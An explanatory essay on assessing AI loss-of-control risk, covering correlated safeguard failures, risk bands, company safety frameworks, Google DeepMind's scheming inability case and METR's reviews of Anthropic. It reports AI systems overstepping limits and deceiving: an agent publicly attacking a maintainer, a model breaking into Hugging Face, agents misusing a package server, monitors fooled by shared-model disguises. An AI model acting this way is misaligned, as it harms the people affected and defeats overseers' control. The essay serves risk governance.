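Suppose a company relies on three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its output, and a monitor that reviews its actions. In tests of each one separately, each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail in

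0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of cases.

Now suppose that in 2% of cases something defeats all three together. Perhaps the filter and the monitor are both built on the same model as the agent, so a disguise that fools one fools them all. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so in the remaining 98% of cases each must fail at a rate q that satisfies

0.02 + 0.98q = 0.10

which makes q about 8.16%. If the failures in those cases are independent, the chance that all three fail is

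0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 0.0205

or 2.05%. That is about 20 times the first answer, although every safeguard has the same test results as before.

A company would have to test its safeguards together, not one at a time, to tell these situations apart. In 300 joint tests, it should expect about six complete failures if the shared cause exists, and most likely none if the failures are independent.

The shared cause also changes which improvements are worth paying for:

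| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Halve each safeguard's other failures | 2.01% |
| Add a fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 2.00% |
| Add a fourth that fails independently 10% of the time | 0.21% |

The fourth row assumes a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as a missing permission, which a disguised request cannot get around.

Although the figures are invented, the problem is real. Failures can share a cause, such as the deadline pressure that Carlucci and colleagues describe or the model's own reasoning. For example, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor missed Mythos 5's misbehaviour because it repeated the model's mistake.

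### Bands of likelihood and severity

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact figures, which gives assessors a common scale for comparing many hazards even when the evidence for each one is thin. Their nine likelihood levels run from LL-8, which covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, down to LL-0, for events less likely than one in a trillion. Each level applies to a stated period, such as a year. The six levels of harm severity run from HSL-1 (marginal but not trivial) to HSL-6 (globally catastrophic), and take into account harms such as deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. An assessor may give several pairs of likelihood and severity levels to a scenario that could turn out mildly or badly. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

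To find the likelihood, the assessor divides a scenario into steps and estimates the chance of each one given that the earlier steps have happened. For the bookkeeping firm, one scenario is the permanent loss of a month's invoices within a year. Say the firm puts the chance that the agent attempts a wrongful deletion at 80%, the chance that its account allows it at 50%, since nobody has checked the settings, and the chance that the backup then fails at 50%, since nobody has ever tested it. The result is

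0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

which is odds of 1:4, in the highest likelihood band. If the firm checks the account and can reduce the second figure to one in 1,000, the total drops to one in 2,500. The firm could be badly wrong about the agent and this repair would still cut the risk 500-fold.

The condition "given that the earlier steps have happened" can change the figures considerably. If the account that can delete invoices can also delete the backups, the third figure is closer to 100% than to 50%. At the company with three safeguards, the second fails about 27% of the time once the first has failed, and the third fails about 77% of the time once both have failed. The chance that all three fail is therefore 10% × 27% × 77%, or about 2%, rather than the 0.1% given by 10% × 10% × 10%.

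The invoice scenario would rank at or near the bottom of the severity scale because it affects one small firm. The same agent could cause more severe harm if many firms used it. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider how harms spread, for example by accumulating or by occurring in many places at once because those places depend on similar systems. If 100,000 firms bought the agent with the same faulty default settings, an update that made it delete more readily could leave all of them unable to bill their customers in the same week.

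Bands suit this kind of evidence because it doesn't support precise estimates. However, odds of 1:9 and 1:11 fall in different bands despite being nearly the same, while 1:2 and 1:9 share a band. For each group of a system's features, the framework reports the highest risk level of any scenario. This sensibly prevents milder scenarios from diluting a serious one, but it also gives ten serious scenarios the same headline figure as one. Readers can see the difference only in the accompanying matrix, which counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity.

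### What a severity score measures

A high score can mean quite different things on different scales:

| Scale | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| METR's catalogue | Only strong oversight would have caught or stopped the agent |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | The evidence of scheming is strong, and the behaviour was strategic or covert |
| Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks | The jailbreak gives people dangerous help that they could not easily get elsewhere |
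| Wisakanto and colleagues | The scenario could cause great loss of life or other large-scale damage |

The highest-scoring incident in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection, at 8 out of 9, involved matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected an agent's code change, the agent published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The post harmed one person, while the 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business surely did more damage. The outage scored lower because it was weaker evidence of scheming. Anyone who used these scores to decide which harms to prevent first would therefore get the order wrong. The researchers offer them as a guide to what deserves further investigation.

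Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity and persistence. A "deviation" is the mildest and causes limited harm. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is severe and permanent.

On this scale, the incidents of July and August 2026 look like deviations. The most serious, OpenAI's, ended when the company shut down its test. The deletion of student data would also be a deviation, even if nobody ever recovered the files, because permanently losing data is not the same as permanently losing control of the agent.

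METR's 44 incidents, the 698 from X and the 1.9% of coding sessions all seem to belong at or below the lowest of the three degrees. They could help estimate how often deviations happen, but even many more of them would not directly show how often a deviation turns into something worse, since nobody has recorded a case of strict loss of control. Aviation investigators partly address this problem by learning from near misses, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues propose using their incidents in the same way. But airlines have also had crashes, so investigators know what a near miss could have led to.

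### Can anyone put a number on loss of control?

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, argue that developers should describe how each hazard could lead to harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of every path. They consider tests of a model's capabilities valuable but insufficient without such scenarios, because no one can tell from a test score how much harm to expect. They note that industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine such probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events.

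Carlucci and colleagues object that there is too little data on loss of control to quantify scenarios, which is partly why they chose STPA and FRAM, methods that don't need failure rates. A nuclear engineer can estimate the chance that a pump will fail from decades of records, but nobody has comparable records of an AI system keeping its developer locked out.

Errors in the estimates for individual steps also multiply. If a path to strict loss of control has four steps, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low, the estimate for the whole path could be 81 times too high or too low. An estimate of 0.1% would then be compatible with a true probability anywhere from about one in 80,000 to 8%. Wisakanto and colleagues' wide bands are one response to this, but a range that large would cover several of them.

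Defenders of quantification could reply that a company that deploys a model has already judged the odds, and that writing the judgement down opens it to criticism. They could add that a comparison may be reliable even when the total is not. If a company halves the chance of the first step and leaves the others unchanged, it halves the risk of the whole path, whether the original figure was one in 80,000 or 8%. The example of the three safeguards also supports them, because without the arithmetic a company might well have paid for a fourth filter that made almost no difference.

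The same example also supports Carlucci and colleagues. Every failure rate in the first calculation was right, but the result was wrong by a factor of 20 because the calculation left out the shared cause. The company could have measured each safeguard separately for years without discovering the error. To find it, someone had to ask what the safeguards had in common, which depends on how the company built its system.

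The two sides disagree less than it seems if they consider each step separately. A developer can measure how often its agents try to exceed their permissions, how often its monitors miss the attempt, and how long its staff take to respond. SaferAI is right that the developer should put figures on these steps, with ranges. But Carlucci and colleagues have the better argument about whether people could regain control of a much more capable system that was resisting them, where a figure would mostly reflect the assessor's opinion.

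A step can quickly change from one kind to the other. In early May 2026, OpenAI could hardly have estimated the chance that its agents would turn a package server into a message board, because nobody seems to have thought of it. By early July, OpenAI's servers held records of agents doing this. An estimate of the chance that they would do it again would have rested on a single case, but it would have been high enough to justify delaying the restart.

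## Who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

If the bookkeeping firm has checked its agent's account and put the yearly chance of losing a month's invoices at one in 2,500, its owner still has to decide whether that is low enough. The owner can reasonably decide alone, because the firm would bear nearly all of the loss. The developer of an advanced AI model also decides largely by itself how much residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place, to accept, but other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, but it also stands to lose money and time if it concludes that the risk is too high.

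### What the companies' frameworks cover

Developers of the most capable models use safety frameworks to describe how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the law now requires some of them to publish these frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each deal differently with a model that might undermine its own safeguards.

OpenAI's main document, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

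The ability to undermine safeguards is not one of the tracked capabilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, lists it among the "research categories", along with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. OpenAI studies the dangers in these categories, but no test result in them triggers stronger safeguards by itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, partly fills this gap by setting risk tiers for loss of control. In August, the company also announced a revision of the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

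Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In each report, Anthropic argues for an overall level of risk, including the risk that a model will act against the company from inside.

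Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the 2025 version and the alert thresholds that Google DeepMind sets below those levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level.

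| Company | What it examines | What triggers stronger measures | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Three tracked capabilities; undermining safeguards is a research topic | A High or Critical rating | Leadership, after advice from an internal group |
| Anthropic | Covert capabilities, signs of misalignment, and how well its monitoring works | Thresholds in its policy, and the judgement in each Risk Report | The company |
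| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness, among other capabilities | An alert threshold or critical capability level | The company |

These documents leave the companies a great deal of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

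Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research questions instead of safeguards. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many wrote that they "may consider" steps as serious as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. The scores date from late 2025 and are based on companies' written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score.

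Frameworks also change. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

### It cannot, it would not, or something would stop it

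A company that accepts the risk of using a model usually relies on one or more of three arguments, which Stelling and colleagues call inability, alignment and control. The bookkeeping firm could make any of them about its agent:

| Argument | The firm's version | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do serious harm | The agent could not work out how to delete an invoice | Tests in which skilled people try hard to bring out the dangerous ability, with the tools the model will really have, and grounds for thinking it is not holding back |
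| Alignment: the model would not do serious harm | The agent could delete invoices but reliably chooses not to | Observations of what the model does when nobody has asked for harm, in settings it does not take for tests, and knowledge of what its training rewarded |
| Control: safeguards would stop it | The account has no permission to delete | Tests in which a capable model tries to beat all the safeguards together, and measurements of how fast staff respond |

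Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support while models are weak. If an agent fails at a task even with expert help, its intentions hardly matter. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and this can happen quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company relying only on inability would have had less than a month to prepare another argument.

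Companies may also rely on a model's inability to cause harm without writing that argument down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect accepted an inability argument and omitted monitoring because of it, so the control was missing when the argument turned out to be wrong. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, which helps to explain why a company might prefer to assume that a model doesn't need it.

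The faster AI systems are developed, the sooner each test result goes out of date. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a finding that a system can't do something would hold for about three months if it would have held for six a year earlier.

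Growing capability can also weaken the other arguments, since a better model may be better at recognising tests and finding holes in its safeguards. Developers can respond by training the model more carefully or adding barriers. They can do much less to save an inability argument, because the abilities that undermine it are often the ones customers pay for.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

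Google DeepMind published an unusually clear inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerns scheming, and its two main premises are:

severe harm requires top human-level stealth AND situational awareness

the model lacks that stealth OR lacks enough situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals were. The argument therefore doesn't require proof that the model's goals are good, which would be much harder to provide. Google DeepMind tested the second premise with proxy tasks and published the tests.

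Six people spent one day a week for three months on the outside review. They praised Google DeepMind for setting out its reasoning openly but concluded that it had not established the first premise. People have caused enormous damage without stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both companies had ordinary oversight, but the damage happened because the usual checks let someone's change through to a privileged system.

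The reviewers defined severe harm as starting at $1 billion in losses or about 100 deaths, because the safety case had no definition. The Knight Capital loss falls short of that threshold, but the CrowdStrike example meets it, and one counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something is always necessary.

Google DeepMind could fairly answer that both cases were accidents, whereas its argument was about scheming. That answer defends the premise about situational awareness better than the premise about stealth. An AI agent with its own goals could submit a single harmful change, just as a careless engineer could, and would not need months of expert concealment if the change passed the usual checks. It might still need to know something about its situation to choose the right moment. The reviewers also found paths to severe harm that need neither stealth nor situational awareness. Ordinary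 unreliability is enough if people trust an agent with a system where a mistake is catastrophic. A safety case about scheming can exclude such paths, but a manager deciding whether to use the model has to consider them.

The reviewers also found other parts of the first premise weakly supported. Google DeepMind cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that situational awareness is necessary, but the reviewers thought these works supported only the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Google DeepMind also asserted that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers considered its support for this an intuitive analogy with little evidence behind it.

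The argument's scope was also unclear. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. A low chance of failure might be acceptable for a research assistant but not for an agent that can change Google Search. The reviewers also could not establish whether anyone at Google DeepMind had used the safety case in decisions about Gemini 2.5, or whether it was only a research exercise.

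They also wanted the case to have a stated end date, or at least a list of observations that would invalidate it. Google DeepMind assumes in its safety argument that the model lacks certain abilities, including situational awareness. But situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the company has a commercial reason to develop it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic uses all three arguments in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The company argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It is less confident in the safeguards if hidden misalignment does affect all of a model's behaviour, and calls a catastrophe in that case only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

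In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the increase to its recent cybersecurity incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so a low rating from those methods is weak evidence that the risk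 is low.

Anthropic and METR therefore reached the same conclusion but disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported it. This disagreement matters more for the next model than for this one. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, each more capable model will have less of that protection, and Anthropic can't assume the August rating still applies.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic combines several modest pieces of evidence into a strong conclusion. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Some of these support only "somewhat unlikely", but the overall claim about hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Combining evidence is legitimate if the pieces are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with odds of 1:4 that a model is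 secretly misaligned, and makes three observations that are each three times as likely if it is not. The odds fall to

1 : (4 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 1:108

But if a model that recognises tests would produce two of the observations for the same reason, the second of the two adds no evidence, and the odds are only 1:36. Anthropic lists undetected awareness of tests among the limitations of its assessment, and warns that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

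METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. It suggested changes before publication, and the reviewers made minor ones without altering any conclusion. Anthropic has announced better access for independent evaluators, but the new terms did not yet apply to this review.

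Two other reviews concern the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of the risk as "very low". In the August edition, Anthropic judged that its models had not crossed its warning threshold, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, though less confidently than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic had revised the threshold since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to do so, but it is awkward for the same company to set the threshold, change it and decide whether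 a model has reached it.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes decide not to release a model because of their own safety tests. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

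The Preparedness Framework's main thresholds depend on what a model can do, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, which means the argument that it was aligned had failed. Since August, OpenAI had required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and the decision suggests that this new standard had some effect. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or how close its successor came to failing it.

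*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

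OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply contradicts the employees' concern. "Many" does not specify how many employees are concerned, and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But employees can see results that the companies have not published, and publicly admitting that their employer's best product is unsafe would be against their financial interest.

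### Why keeping a model internal is not enough

Withholding a model from release prevents a large category of harm because outsiders can't jailbreak it. It does much less to stop a model from overstepping on its own. Agents inside the company may still work on its code, training data and monitoring systems, often with fewer filters than the customer version has. The worst of the summer's test incidents involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

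Anthropic argues in its risk report that misalignment is more likely to lead to a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff "heavily used" an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the report, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering. A mistake or deliberate distortion in that training data could affect the next model before anyone notices.

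According to the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case, the "precursor" pathways described in the first section could let a more capable successor exploit defences that an earlier model had weakened. The earlier model could weaken them unintentionally if staff rely too much on AI to check code and let the checks deteriorate.

Monitoring is meant to catch such problems, but it has gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several episodes at Anthropic. In one, unmonitored agents without restrictions had access to sensitive resources. In another, training exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A model that gets better marks for acceptable-sounding reasoning may learn to write it whether or not it reflects why the model acts, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful.

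Keeping a model internal also reduces the number of people who might notice a problem. Customers, rival companies and independent testers examine a released model in ways its developer did not think of, but before release they see only what the developer shows them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes some progress, a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which all four companies took part. However, the assessment covered one month early in the year, before the models that worried staff in November.

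Both companies have started to judge risk at stages before release. Anthropic reviews models before it deploys them internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate measures for each stage: containment in sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

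An earlier decision is more useful because a dangerous capability can appear partway through training, when the model may already have tools and be running on company servers. It is also harder to make, because the company has to judge a model before it is finished, and tests of earlier versions can't fully support an inability argument about the final one. While its largest planned run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller-scale training to learn how its models would behave.

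### Access to evidence and interest in the verdict

The best argument for letting developers judge is that they have the evidence. They know what their training rewarded, which alerts their staff ignored and how often a model misbehaved in unpublished tests. An outsider with only the published documents could easily reach the wrong conclusion, as METR's experience with Anthropic's withheld examples shows. A developer can also act immediately, whereas a regulator might need weeks to understand the evidence.

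Developers have a strong interest in judging the remaining risk acceptable, and their frameworks let them take competition into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". There is some logic to this, since one company's restraint does little if the same danger is already available elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies measure their risk against one another, they can all end up with lower standards.

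The people who assess risk inside a company also depend on its management. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders found it hard to establish even that. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, which in other industries gives the board an assessment from people other than the managers in charge of the product.

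A company's judgement of its own model is more believable when it goes against the company's immediate interest, as when it announces that the model is too deceptive to release or raises its own estimate of the risk, than when it is reassuring. OpenAI also reported that its new security work had caused high costs and delays. These are reasons to think that the company takes the danger seriously. They are weaker reasons to trust its judgement that the danger has passed, because most of the harm from wrongly accepting the remaining risk would fall on everyone else, while the company would bear the loss from wrongly rejecting it.

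Outside review can correct for this only if reviewers see enough and can say what they found. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much better access than in its review of the misalignment argument, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check the reasons for those conclusions, so they have to rely partly on trust in METR instead of Anthropic.

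Reviewers have limits of their own. The company usually invites them, which gives them some reason to stay on good terms with it. A small team may be able to examine only a sample of the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about them too, so better access would not have produced a definite answer.

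A sensible division of labour would have developers gather the evidence and make the first case for accepting the risk, while independent reviewers could examine all of it and publish their conclusions without a veto. Confidential details could go to a public authority instead of being published. OpenAI supports parts of this. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that test models before deployment and support independent assessments, and OpenAI has separately called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

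The bookkeeping firm's customers can switch firms if they think its owner is careless with records, but the people who would be harmed by a catastrophe at an AI company have no such option. The reviewers who examined Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments also had no power to stop either company from using its models.
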